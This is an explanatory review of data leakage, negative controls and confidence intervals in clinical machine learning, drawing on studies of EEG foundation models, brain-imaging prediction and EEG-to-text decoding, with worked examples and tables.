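*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known study that made this mistake. The study claimed 91% accuracy in identifying suicidal young people from brain scans, and the journal later retracted it. A reanalysis that removed the leak found no predictive power. The retracted study had been cited 254 times.

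### Which preprocessing leaks matter?

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues deliberately introduced several leaks and measured the effect of each (*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, 2024). They used functional MRI scans from four large studies of children and young people to predict age, a reasoning score and attention problems. Their main model was a penalised linear regression on the strength of connections between brain regions.

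The table shows results from one of the four studies, which had about 400 to 600 participants. The first row gives the correlation between predicted and actual values without leakage, and the other rows show how much each leak changed it.

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Feature selection on all data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
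| Relatives in both training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Site correction on all data | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Covariate removal on all data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leakage inflated performance most where the true signal was weakest. The scans held almost no information about attention problems, yet selecting features on all the data, including the test data, raised the correlation to 0.48, which would look like a publishable finding.

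Covariate removal means subtracting the estimated effect of a nuisance variable, such as head motion, from the data. Doing this for the training and test groups together lowered the scores. This is probably because the remaining values must balance out across the whole dataset, so a chance pattern in the training group comes with the opposite pattern in the test group. Researchers who make this mistake may miss a real effect.

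These are averages from large samples, and individual small studies can be much less predictable. In one of the four datasets, having relatives in both the training and test data changed the reasoning correlation by anywhere from −0.34 to +0.25 in samples of 100 people, and from −0.12 to +0.13 in samples of 400. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more vulnerable to leakage than their linear models, because networks can memorise data.

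Site correction is the most debatable case. Scanners at different hospitals produce systematically different values, so researchers often rescale each hospital's data using its own mean and standard deviation. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether they estimated these numbers from all participants or only from the training data.

Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, did find an effect when they held out whole sites. They tried to detect autism from the brain scans of 871 people at 17 sites. Correcting the held-out site's data using its own unlabelled scans raised a random forest's AUROC by 0.031 and a combined model's by 0.024. The gains for the other imaging models were smaller or absent, and none of those was statistically significant. The two studies'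 results probably differ because Rosenblatt and colleagues split people at random, so nearly every site was already in the training data.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on how a clinic would use the model. A hospital that collects a few dozen unlabelled scans before using the model can apply the same correction, but one that needs a result for its first patient can't. Rosenblatt and colleagues also warn that the leak would probably be large if one site scanned the patients and another scanned the controls.

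Sasse and colleagues distinguish processing that uses one recording at a time, such as dividing an EEG by its own standard deviation, from steps that combine several people's data, such as filling in missing values with a group average. Only the second kind can carry information between patients, so researchers should fit those steps on the training patients and then apply them unchanged to the test patients. Many studies don't make clear whether they did this. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a review in which ten of 57 brain-imaging studies may have reduced the number of features using the whole dataset before splitting it.

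### Choosing the model by its test score

Researchers make many choices while training a network, including when to stop, how fast to update the weights and which layer to take features from. If they base these choices on the test score, the test set becomes a validation set and the study no longer has a separate test set.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can inflate the result by several points even when the model has learned nothing more, as in Suo and colleagues' search through 80 checkpoints. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* acknowledges that it used test data to choose the layer in some of its analyses, and presents those results only as upper bounds.

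Ubaida and colleagues examined a pipeline that combined several leaks. It detected autism from brain scans and questionnaires with a reported balanced accuracy of 0.999. They removed the leaks in steps:

1. **Questionnaires that contained the answer.** Two of the datasets labelled a person as autistic whenever ten answers added up to at least 4 (for toddlers) or 7 (for adults), and the model received those same ten answers. Without these datasets, balanced accuracy was 0.637.
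2. **Test-set selection and invented outputs.** The code kept whichever checkpoint scored best on the held-out hospital, and it generated some of the model's "predictions" from the true labels. Fixing both gave 0.557.
3. **Combining models on the test participants.** The code chose how much weight to give each model using the same people it then scored. The researchers fixed this and also switched to the best system they had, so the score rose to 0.646.
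4. **Site correction.** Fitting it on the training hospitals only gave the final figure of 0.632.

This sequence doesn't isolate the effect of test-set selection, because the second step fixed two problems at once. But once the researchers stopped choosing checkpoints using data from the held-out hospital, the original network gave almost everyone the same diagnosis.

To prevent this, researchers can make every choice on validation patients and run the test once at the end. Nested cross-validation repeats this process on different splits of a small dataset, but the extra training runs are a real obstacle for large models. Ubaida and colleagues needed 238 runs for their main protocol, but their networks were small, so the whole set of experiments took about an hour. At two hours a run, as in the LaBraM stress study, 238 runs would take about 20 days on one graphics card.

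### Duplicates, relatives and repeat visits

Researchers who split their data by patient identifier can still put the same person in both the training and test sets if that person has two identifiers. The CHB-MIT EEG dataset has 24 case folders but only 23 patients, because the folder chb21 holds later recordings of the child in chb01. A study that holds out one folder at a time will test on this child twice, each time after training on the child's other recordings, unless it merges the two folders. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) merged them.

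Some datasets don't identify which recordings came from the same patient. One is CAUEEG, a Korean dementia dataset from which Zare also used 1,187 recordings. Its documentation does mark some recordings as free of patient overlap, and Zare used 172 of these as a check. Classical features scored an AUROC of 0.717 on them, close to the 0.734 in the main analysis, so repeat visits probably did not inflate that result much.

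Researchers don't always split data by patient, even when patient identifiers are available. Every TCGA slide has a barcode that identifies the patient, yet Zhang and colleagues found that 83.1% of the patients in WSI-Bench's test set are also in its training set. WSI-VQA, another benchmark drawn from TCGA, shares no patients between its training and test sets. But every hospital in its test set also supplied training slides, so a model could still use hospital-specific features as a shortcut.

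Splitting relatives between the training and test sets causes a milder form of leakage. Brain structure and function are partly inherited, so a twin in the training set resembles a noisy copy of the twin in the test set. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested this with 563 pairs of twins. Putting twins on both sides of the split raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two measures. These increases are small compared with the effect of true duplicates, and keeping families together when splitting the data is a simple way to avoid them.

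### One benchmark, many papers

Test data can also leak when many teams reuse the same test set. If dozens of teams develop models for one public dataset and mostly publish the ones that beat the previous best, the field as a whole is selecting models on the test set, even if each team runs its final test only once. Later models also inherit the design choices that happened to suit those particular patients.

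It is hard to measure how much this inflates clinical scores, since a drop on new data can have other causes. In a blind challenge to detect autism from brain scans, the best entries reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on a private test set and 0.72 at an outside site that the organisers added later. Keeping the test set private should have limited this kind of selection, so differences between the sites probably caused much of the drop.

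Zare's results are consistent with leakage through benchmark reuse but don't prove it. On CHB-MIT, a standard benchmark, REVE scored 0.793 and the best classical method 0.739. On CAUEEG, which none of the earlier EEG benchmarks that Zare reviewed had used, all five pretrained models scored between 0.527 and 0.677, below the 0.734 for classical features. But the CHB-MIT task is seizure detection and the CAUEEG task is dementia detection, which could explain the difference by itself.

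The best remedy is to test the model on data that played no part in its development. Organisers can also keep the test labels private and limit the number of submissions.

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is a running list of reviews that found leakage errors. Its latest update, from May 2024, covers 41 reviews in 30 fields, which together found errors in 648 papers. In one of those reviews, 48 of 71 clinical prediction papers had selected features on training and test data together. Because the list only includes reviews that found problems, it is evidence that leakage is widespread but can't be used to estimate the share of all papers affected. The update also predates most of the EEG foundation models discussed here.

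### A checklist for reading a paper

1. **Pretraining data.** Find the list of datasets used to pretrain the encoder. If the test dataset or its parent archive is on it, check whether pretraining used labels or written reports.
2. **Feature selection.** Look for group comparisons on the whole dataset before the split. If the model then uses the features that differed, disregard the score.
3. **Preprocessing.** For every step that combines several people's data, check that the researchers fitted it on training patients only.
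4. **Model choice.** Find out which patients decided the stopping point, the learning rate, the layer and the cutoff. If the paper mentions no validation set, assume that the test set decided.
5. **Identity.** Compare the number of patients with the number of folders or recordings, and look for repeat visits and relatives.
6. **Inputs.** Ask whether someone could work out the diagnosis from the inputs by hand, as with the autism questionnaires.
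7. **Fresh data.** Check whether the model has faced at least one dataset that its developers did not use while building it.

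## Can a model pass a test on new patients without learning the disease?

A model can pass such a test if something other than the disease separates patients from controls in the study cohort. A subject-wise split stops the model from recognising people it trained on, but the test subjects still come from the same cohort, so the same difference can separate patients from controls there too.

Suppose EEG power falls steeply from low to high frequencies in 27 of the 36 Alzheimer's patients from Thessaloniki, but in only 8 of the 29 healthy controls. (The 27 and 8 are invented.) A model that learns "steep means Alzheimer's" from 52 of these people will be right about most of the other 13, and its balanced accuracy over the whole cross-validation will be about 74%. The score would be the same whether the steep slope came from the disease, a drug the patients take, their age, the way the clinic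 recorded them, or chance, since 65 people is a small sample.

A model that scores well on new people may have learned a true marker of the disease, traits of the people or recordings that happen to correlate with the diagnosis in this cohort, or a mixture of the two. Only a true marker gives much reason to expect the same score at another hospital.

### How much of a model's features is identity?

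In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung looked for the answer in the features of LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, using five diagnostics. They picked four small datasets that differ in whether the label can change within a person and whether earlier research had established an EEG marker that holds across people. Mental arithmetic is known to change the slow rhythms over the front of the head and the 10 Hz rhythm at the back. An expert panel cites a slower and weaker 10 Hz rhythm as a marker of Alzheimer's disease. Sleep deprivation and chronic stress have no agreed marker. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers predicted that it would make the label show more strongly in the features only for the datasets with an established marker.

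Their basic tool is variance decomposition. Each five-second window of EEG gives a list of features, and the windows scatter around their overall average. The share of that scatter due to identity is

Σ nₚ‖f̄ₚ − f̄‖² / Σ ‖fᵢ − f̄‖²

where fᵢ is the features of window i, f̄ is the overall average, and f̄ₚ is the average of person p's nₚ windows. The label's share uses the same formula, with the average of each class in place of the average of each person. In the earlier toy example with Ana and Ben, where the only feature is peak frequency, identity explains more than 99% of the variance and the diagnosis less than 0.1%.

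Identity explains a small share of the variance even in random numbers, because people's averages over a limited number of windows differ by chance. With S people and N windows, the expected share is (S − 1)/(N − 1). The Alzheimer's comparison had 65 people and 9,701 windows, so the expected share was 0.66%. The measured shares were 46% to 59%.

Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, identity explained 13 to 89 times as much variance as random numbers would. These ratios depend heavily on the number of windows. The stress data had the smallest identity shares, about 20%, but ratios of 63 to 71, because the random baseline for 4,421 windows from 14 people was only 0.29%. The shares are easier to interpret, so the table gives their range over the three models.

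| Dataset | People | Label varies within a person? | Established marker? | Identity share, frozen | Identity share, fine-tuned | Change in label share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | Yes | Yes | 27–30% | 45–60% | +1.5 to +8.4 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 65 | No | Yes | 46–59% | 79–82% | +0.6 to +6.6 |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 | Yes | No | 31–39% | 49–51% | −1.9 to −0.1 |
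| Chronic stress | 14 | No | No | 18–21% | 53–81% | −0.5 to +0.8 |

Fine-tuning raised the identity share in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 points. The largest increases were on the stress data, where the models are no better than chance on new people. When each person has only one label, a network can fit the labels by making the features of each person's windows more similar, which would raise the share. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share also rose where everyone had data from both classes. Lin, Wu and Jung suggest that fine-tuning strengthens whatever directions already dominate the pretrained features.

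Part of the rise could also be an artefact. In a related experiment, the researchers pooled features from the five networks trained in five-fold cross-validation. If they did the same here, all of a person's features would come from one network, so differences between the networks would be counted as differences between people.

As predicted, the label's share grew in all six combinations with an established marker and stayed close to zero in the other six. The two ranges overlap slightly, contrary to the paper's description, because REVE gained only 0.6 points on Alzheimer's disease, which has a marker, while CBraMod gained 0.8 on stress, which does not. A larger problem for the paper's p-value of 0.0022 is that the 12 results come from only four datasets. Chance alone would rank the two datasets with a marker above the other two in one case out of six. The researchers treat the test as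 a summary of the size of the effect and say that the pattern needs a second dataset of each kind.

### Erasing the person from the features

A large identity share doesn't prove that a model uses identity to make its predictions. Lin, Wu and Jung therefore removed identity from the features and measured what happened to the label. The method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), works roughly as follows:

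1. Average the features of each person's windows.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ. With k people there are at most k − 1 of them.
3. Remove those directions from every window, while changing the features as little as possible.

After this, no linear classifier can tell the people apart. For the 36 people in the arithmetic study, the method removes 35 of LaBraM's 200 dimensions.

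Before erasure, a linear classifier could identify the person a window came from with a balanced accuracy of 59% to 99.5%. After erasure, it did no better than chance in any of the 12 combinations. Some identity information remained that only a nonlinear classifier could detect. From REVE's features for the sleep-deprivation data, a small neural network still identified the person with a balanced accuracy of 56%, where chance is about 3%.

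Erasure improved the detection of mental arithmetic by 12 points for LaBraM, 6 for CBraMod and 7 for REVE. To see why, suppose that arithmetic lowers some feature by 1 in everyone, but that people's resting values range from 5 to 15. No single cutoff works for everyone. Subtracting each person's average puts rest at 0.5 and arithmetic at −0.5, so a cutoff of zero works for all of them.

All three models also gained between 4 and 27 points in three other datasets with established markers. In two datasets without such markers, the change ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 5. A clinic may not be able to reproduce these gains. The number of erased directions matches the number of people in the whole dataset, which suggests that the held-out people's recordings helped define those directions. To erase a new person's average in the same way, the clinic would need recordings of that person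 both at rest and doing arithmetic.

The method can't be used to answer the question for a diagnosis. The difference between the average patient and the average control is a combination of individual people's averages, so erasing identity also erases the diagnosis, even if the model has learned a perfect marker.

### What the Alzheimer's score could still mean

Another of the five diagnostics does bear on Alzheimer's disease. The researchers split each EEG spectrum into its smooth background and the rhythmic peaks on top of it, removed one or the other from the recordings, and recomputed the features. Removing the background made a classifier 9 to 19 points worse at identifying people from LaBraM and CBraMod features, but made little difference with REVE. Alzheimer's detection accuracy changed by only −2.8, +3.1 and −0.1 points in the three models. This is evidence against one version of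 the misleading-trait explanation, the invented one at the start of this section.

Removing the rhythmic peaks also changed Alzheimer's detection by no more than half a point. That is surprising, because the established marker is a change in one of those peaks. Either the models use something else to detect Alzheimer's patients, or the subtraction left most of the rhythm in place. The balanced accuracies of 75% to 81% on this dataset are therefore still consistent with all three explanations.

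The remaining two diagnostics are more useful for labels that change. One trains a classifier on the output of each layer, which shows at which layers information about the label appears and disappears. On the Alzheimer's data, the score peaked at 78% to 83% about a sixth of the way through the networks, then declined toward the final layer.

The other diagnostic measures how a change of state shifts each person's features and whether the shift is in the same direction for everyone. The average cosine similarity between people's shifts was 0.07 to 0.15 for arithmetic and about zero for sleep deprivation, where 1 would mean that everyone's features shift in the same direction. Losing a night's sleep shifted each person's features in a different direction, so a model trained on 29 people learns little that applies to the 30th. This fits the models' near-chance accuracy of 48% to 56%.

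Lin, Wu and Jung conclude that researchers should record each person in both states when the label can change. When it can't, as in dementia, they argue that more recording won't separate the disease from the person, and that researchers need independent evidence that the features reflect physiology. Matching patients and controls on age and medication would also help, but matching rules out only the alternative explanations that researchers have thought of.

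The study has other limits. Each dataset had at most 65 people, and the researchers did not tune the models separately for each dataset. Removing part of a signal shows what the features depend on, but not why.

### Four negative controls

Zare instead ran negative controls on the frozen encoders LaBraM, CBraMod, REVE, BIOT and EEGMamba. EEGMamba has 3.3 million parameters and also learned by filling in hidden signal. Each control tests one alternative explanation.

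| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classical features with a simple classifier | The task is easy without a foundation model | Both methods may rely on the same misleading trait |
| The same network with random weights | The network's design and the classifier are enough, without pretraining | Pretraining may have helped the model to recognise people or equipment |
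| Shuffled labels | The classifier has so many features that it scores well on any labels | Any trait that tracks the real labels, because shuffling breaks that link too |
| Fine-tuning on scrambled labels | Any extra training on similar recordings gives the same gain | The correct labels may have taught the model a misleading trait |

The shuffled-label control is weaker here than in the version by Chaibub Neto and colleagues. Under a segment-wise split, a model that recognises people still scores high on shuffled labels, which reveals the problem. Under a subject-wise split, shuffling brings the score down to chance whether the model had learned the disease, the patients' age or the clinic's equipment. A model that detects Alzheimer's patients by their age could pass all four controls.

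### Dementia in Korean recordings

The hardest test was to separate normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia in CAUEEG, the dementia dataset from a hospital in Seoul. Zare trained and tested a new classifier on these recordings for each encoder, so the results measure how useful the features are in an unfamiliar cohort but are not external validation of a finished model.

All five encoders had a lower AUROC, averaged over the three classes, than the classical features (0.734). BIOT (0.677) and CBraMod (0.669) came closest, while REVE (0.568), EEGMamba (0.537) and LaBraM (0.527) were not far above chance.

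REVE also failed the random-weights control. With the same classifier on repeated splits, pretrained REVE averaged 0.570, while three copies with random weights averaged 0.667. A random network can score above chance because its filters turn the signal into hundreds of varied features, some of which happen to be informative.

The way Zare prepared the signal may account for some of these results, so they may be weaker evidence against the encoders than they appear. Zare rescaled the signal to a standard deviation of one in the other four datasets used for clinical tasks, but fed the Korean recordings to the frozen encoders in volts, without rescaling. A typical EEG amplitude of 20 microvolts is 0.00002 volts, so these inputs were tens of thousands of times smaller than the others. This would affect the classical features much less, since most of them do not depend on the overall scale.

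The fourth control supports the same conclusion. Zare fine-tuned REVE with LoRA on Western recordings, then trained a classifier on its features for the Korean data, this time in microvolts. REVE scored 0.707 on the three-way task when the Western labels were correct and 0.704 when they were scrambled. The frozen model scored 0.568, but Zare warns that the adapted and frozen scores aren't comparable because the units and classifiers differed.

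The comparison between correct and scrambled labels is also imprecise, because the two runs used different classifier settings. On a two-class version of the task, the scores were 0.8397 and 0.8392, but the runs with correct labels were allowed to train for twice as long. Zare concludes only that there is no evidence correct Western labels helped.

### Seizures, the best case for pretraining

Zare's most favourable result for pretraining is on CHB-MIT. The task is to tell four-second windows of a seizure from other windows of the same recordings, in children held out of training. REVE scored 0.793 with pretrained weights and averaged 0.691 with random weights, so about two-thirds of its margin above chance needed no pretraining. Random combinations of the raw signal values scored 0.505.

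When Zare shuffled the labels within each child 100 times, the scores averaged 0.502 and none reached the 0.793 obtained with the real labels. The p-value of 0.0099 is 1/101, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give. Because every child has both seizure and non-seizure windows, the child's identity can't explain the score either.

It is still unclear whether REVE beats a good classical method. It leads the strongest one, a combination of many small decision trees on an extended set of features, by 5.4 points. The interval runs from −0.4 to 11.2, so the results from 23 children don't settle whether REVE is better.

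Two details of the set-up could have biased the comparison in opposite directions. Seizures can have high amplitude, but rescaling each window removed that information, and Zare no longer had the original signal to test a method that uses amplitude. REVE was given the wrong electrode positions for 12 of the 18 channels.

The negative result was clearer for Alzheimer's disease. Pretrained BIOT scored 0.836 at separating the Thessaloniki patients from healthy controls, while BIOT with random weights and the extended classical features both scored 0.835. For Alzheimer's against frontotemporal dementia, REVE led the classical features by 9.6 points, but the interval ran from −3.2 to 23.4.

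Zare requires a claimed advantage to meet four conditions:

- The encoder beats the strongest classical method.
- The interval around that lead excludes zero.
- The pretraining data do not overlap with the test dataset or a closely related source.
- The encoder beats its own random-weight version and passes the label controls.

None of the six tasks met all four conditions. Zare wrote the conditions after seeing the results, so they are a proposal for future studies rather than a test fixed in advance. The controls were also uneven. For example, the scrambled-label control covered only REVE, and the Korean task had no shuffled-label control.

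### Features reveal which dataset a recording came from

Zare also trained a classifier to predict whether a recording came from Thessaloniki or Seoul. Its AUROC was 1.000 with every encoder, and stayed at 1.000 when Zare compressed the features to 50 dimensions or equalised the groups at 88 recordings each. With shuffled dataset labels, the average AUROCs ranged from 0.488 to 0.506.

This result is unsurprising for most of the encoders because of the difference in units. For REVE, Zare repeated the test after filtering both datasets to the same frequencies and rescaling every window, and the AUROC was still 0.999. REVE also perfectly separated the Thessaloniki recordings from an American dataset. The cause could be the amplifier, the electrode cap, the processing software, the mix of diagnoses or the people themselves, and this design can't distinguish between these.

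A model can pass without learning the disease if patients and controls come from different datasets. If researchers took their Alzheimer's patients from Thessaloniki and their healthy controls from Seoul, a classifier could reach an AUROC of 1.000 on new people by recognising each dataset's signature, without using any sign of the disease. A subject-wise split would not prevent this. Within a single dataset, everyone shares the same signature, so it can't separate patients from controls unless the clinic recorded the two groups differently. Pathology models can also recognise which hospital prepared a slide.

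### Language models that ignored the brain

Noise is an even simpler control, and it exposed a serious error in research on turning EEG into text. These studies usually use the ZuCo recordings, in which people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while researchers tracked their eyes. In the standard design, a network extracts features from the EEG recorded while the reader looks at each word, and a pretrained language model turns those features into a sentence. Researchers fine-tune the system on pairs of recordings and sentences, then test it on new sentences.

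In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the EEG with random numbers in training, in testing, or in both, for three language models. The table shows BLEU-1 scores for one of them, BART. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that appear in the correct sentence.

| Training input | Test input | With the correct previous words | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
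| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The two score columns differ because of teacher forcing, which gives the language model the correct previous words before it predicts each next one. This is normal in training, but earlier studies had also used it in testing, which multiplied BLEU-1 by 2.6 to 4.5. No real user could supply the correct words. Without teacher forcing, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. For a sentence criticising a film, BART produced one about a man's election to Congress.

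A model trained on noise can't have learned anything about the brain, so its score must come from the language model having learned the typical sentences in the dataset. Since models trained on EEG scored no better, the published scores were not evidence of decoding. The noise control shows that these systems didn't use any information about language in the EEG, but it can't show that there was none.

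Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models on ZuCo and again found no significant difference between EEG and noise. They then collected new data from two people who read sentences and silently recalled them, with some sentences repeated 16 times over four days. The models had to match each recording to a numerical representation of its sentence. The best model's output had a correlation of 0.17 with the correct representation, compared with 0.065 for noise. Without the repetitions, the correlation was only 0.070.

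This is real but narrow evidence that a model can get something from the recordings. The researchers trained a separate model for each person and tested it on sentences that were also in the training data. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that picking a known candidate and transcribing a message exactly need different tests, even though both produce text. The new results measure something close to picking a known candidate.

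Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, designed a model called SemKey to depend on the EEG signal. In their main test, a program had to pick the correct sentence out of 24 by comparing each with the generated text. An older model scored 4.2%, which is chance, the more recent GLIM scored 10.7%, and SemKey scored 16.2%. When the researchers replaced the EEG with noise at test time, SemKey produced gibberish.

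If a model produces gibberish when given noise, that shows only that its output depends on its input, because a network trained on EEG may break down on anything that doesn't resemble EEG. A stricter control would pair each sentence with the EEG from a different sentence.

SemKey could also have reached its 24-way score without reading words from the brain. Readers in the second ZuCo dataset saw only Wikipedia sentences, and SemKey receives the reader's identity and dataset as inputs. A model that could only distinguish Wikipedia sentences from film-review sentences would score about 8%. The length of the recording is another clue, because longer sentences take longer to read. SemKey's output contained 2.7% of the meaningful words in the correct sentences, compared with 2.0% for the older model, which produced the same sentence every time.

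The most recent test compared an EEG decoder with a language model given no EEG. In *EEGHyena2*, Zhou and Liu (2026) built a decoder that receives the first word of each sentence and estimates the sentence's length from the number of words the reader looked at. They gave the same first word and length to Llama-2, without the brain recordings. The decoder scored 21.4 on BLEU-1 and Llama-2 scored 20.8. The decoder also did better by 1.6 points on a measure that rewards correct word order. After the supplied first word, however, its overlap score on meaningful words was only 1.4%, compared with 1.9% for Llama-2.

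## How precise is a score from a few dozen patients?

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 16 of 20 test patients, an accuracy of 80%. Its accuracy on another 20 patients from the same clinic would probably be different. A confidence interval puts a range around the 80%. If researchers repeated the study many times with new patients, a reliable method for calculating 95% intervals would produce ranges that contain the model's true accuracy about 95% of the time.

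The simplest formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and gives 62% to 98%. It breaks down with few patients. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 right, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of test patients and z is 1.96. For 16 correct out of 20, the interval is (0.8 + 0.096 ± 1.96 × 0.102) / 1.192, or 58% to 92%. For 20 out of 20, it is 84% to 100%. The table shows how the interval narrows as n grows and the observed accuracy stays at 80%.

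| Test patients | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

With 20 patients, the model is probably better than a coin toss, but it could be barely useful or very good. Sensitivity and specificity are even less precise, because each uses only part of the test set. If ten of the 20 have the disease and the model detects eight of them, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%.

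In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested common methods for computing confidence intervals on 24 imaging tasks, with 19 trained models per task. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, the metric and how the metric was averaged. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI devices for approval.

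### Count patients, not segments

If the 20 patients supply 100 segments each and the model gets 1,600 of the 2,000 segments right, the Wilson formula with n = 2,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 82%. That interval is far too narrow because the formula assumes independent cases. Segments from the same patient are correlated, so after correcting for the design effect, the 2,000 segments are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

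One solution is to give each patient a single score, such as the average over their segments, and calculate the interval from those scores. Another is to resample whole patients, a form of bootstrap. With 20 patients, researchers draw 20 at random, allowing repeats, keep all the segments from each patient drawn, and recalculate the score. They repeat this perhaps 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used this method for their Parkinson's voice recordings.

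Alve simulated what happens when researchers count segments rather than people. The simulated studies had 20, 40 or 80 participants with 8 to 30 segments per person, and the diagnosis was unrelated to the data. Differences between people accounted for about 74% of the variance in each measurement. Every analysis used a subject-wise split and the same classifier, and only the statistical test differed. A valid test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of these studies.

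| Method | 20 participants | 40 participants | 80 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that treats every window as independent | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap over windows | 67.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap over participants | 15.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Shuffling diagnoses among participants and rerunning the analysis | 10.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Counting each window as a separate observation produced a false discovery in about three out of four studies, and recruiting more people did not help. The average AUROC stayed close to 0.5, so it did not reveal the problem. Bootstrapping over participants still produced too many false discoveries because it treats the model's predictions as fixed and ignores the variation that comes from fitting the model. Each table cell is based on only 40 to 60 simulated studies, so the percentages are approximate.

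The shuffling test can miss real effects in small studies. When Alve added a real effect, the test detected it in 25% of the studies with 20 participants and 93% of those with 80.

The same problem appears in real data. The model that detected depression from students' phone data had an AUROC of 0.636, with an interval over participants of 0.388 to 0.858. When only the random assignment of students to folds changed, the AUROC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 across six assignments.

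### Folds share training data

Researchers who use ten-fold cross-validation often calculate the standard error as S/√10, where S is the standard deviation of the ten fold scores. This formula assumes that the scores are independent, but any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their patients, and an unusual patient affects nine of the ten models.

In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction, which *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) states for K folds as a variance of

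(1/K + 1/(K − 1)) × S²

The added term is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. With ten folds, it makes the standard error 1.45 times as large, raising it from 0.316 × S to 0.459 × S. Suppose the fold accuracies average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The usual formula gives an interval of 68% to 82%, and the corrected one gives 65% to 85%.

In simulations by Varoquaux (2017, *Cross-validation failure*), intervals based on the standard error across folds were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been, which is similar to 1/1.45, or 0.69.

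The correction matters more when researchers repeat cross-validation with new random folds. Each repeat of ten-fold cross-validation adds ten scores but no new patients, so the usual standard error shrinks towards zero. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 score differences between two algorithms, the number that five repeats would produce. The average difference is 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The uncorrected test gives p = 0.000055, and the corrected one gives p = 0.091. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) compared brain foundation models and calculated uncorrected p-values between about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁵⁶, but warned that they are unreliable for this reason.

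The correction is only an approximation. Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can estimate the variance of K-fold cross-validation without bias for every kind of data. *Non-normal Limits* analyses a setting with a single input variable, where the correction makes intervals too wide with few folds and too narrow with many.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derived an exact expression for the variance of a cross-validation estimate. One part depends on which patients the researchers recruited and the other on how they assigned those patients to folds. Repeating the cross-validation can reduce only the second part, which is already small in K-fold designs. To a first approximation, the number of folds doesn't matter either, so switching from five folds to ten won't make the estimate much more precise.

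Researchers often calculate AUROC within each fold and then average the results, which compares patients only with controls in the same fold. For the 36 Alzheimer's patients and 29 controls from Thessaloniki, five folds allow only about 209 of the 1,044 possible patient-control comparisons. O'Connell and Speiser show that this adds noise, which grows with the number of folds, and that a design that compares every pair removes it.

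### The best of many tries

Suppose 20 models independently guess at random the diagnoses of the same 40 test patients, half of whom are ill. Each model gets 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 patients. The best of the 20 scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 26 patients right, or 65% accuracy. The chance that at least one model reaches 65% or more is 56%. With 400 test patients, the best of the 20 would average only about 55%.

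The effect is smaller in practice because the analyses share mistakes, as checkpoints from one training run do. To test how large it could be, Varoquaux took brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, and reversed the labels in every other session so that the true accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard analyses that differed only in the classifier, the smoothing and the number of brain locations. The scores lay between 44% and 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best analysis reached 71% with four.

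Choosing a model by its test score is a form of leakage, and a significance test can fail to account for it. Alve simulated studies of 40 participants with no real effect and picked the best of eight models in each. When he shuffled the diagnoses only after choosing the model, 24% of the studies gave a significant result. When he repeated the model selection for every shuffle, 4% did.

### Why small studies report higher scores

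In a 2018 competition, 49 teams tried to detect depression from brain scans. Their models reached 60% to 65% accuracy on a large independent test set, although many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. More training data should not make a model less accurate, so scores should not fall as studies get larger.

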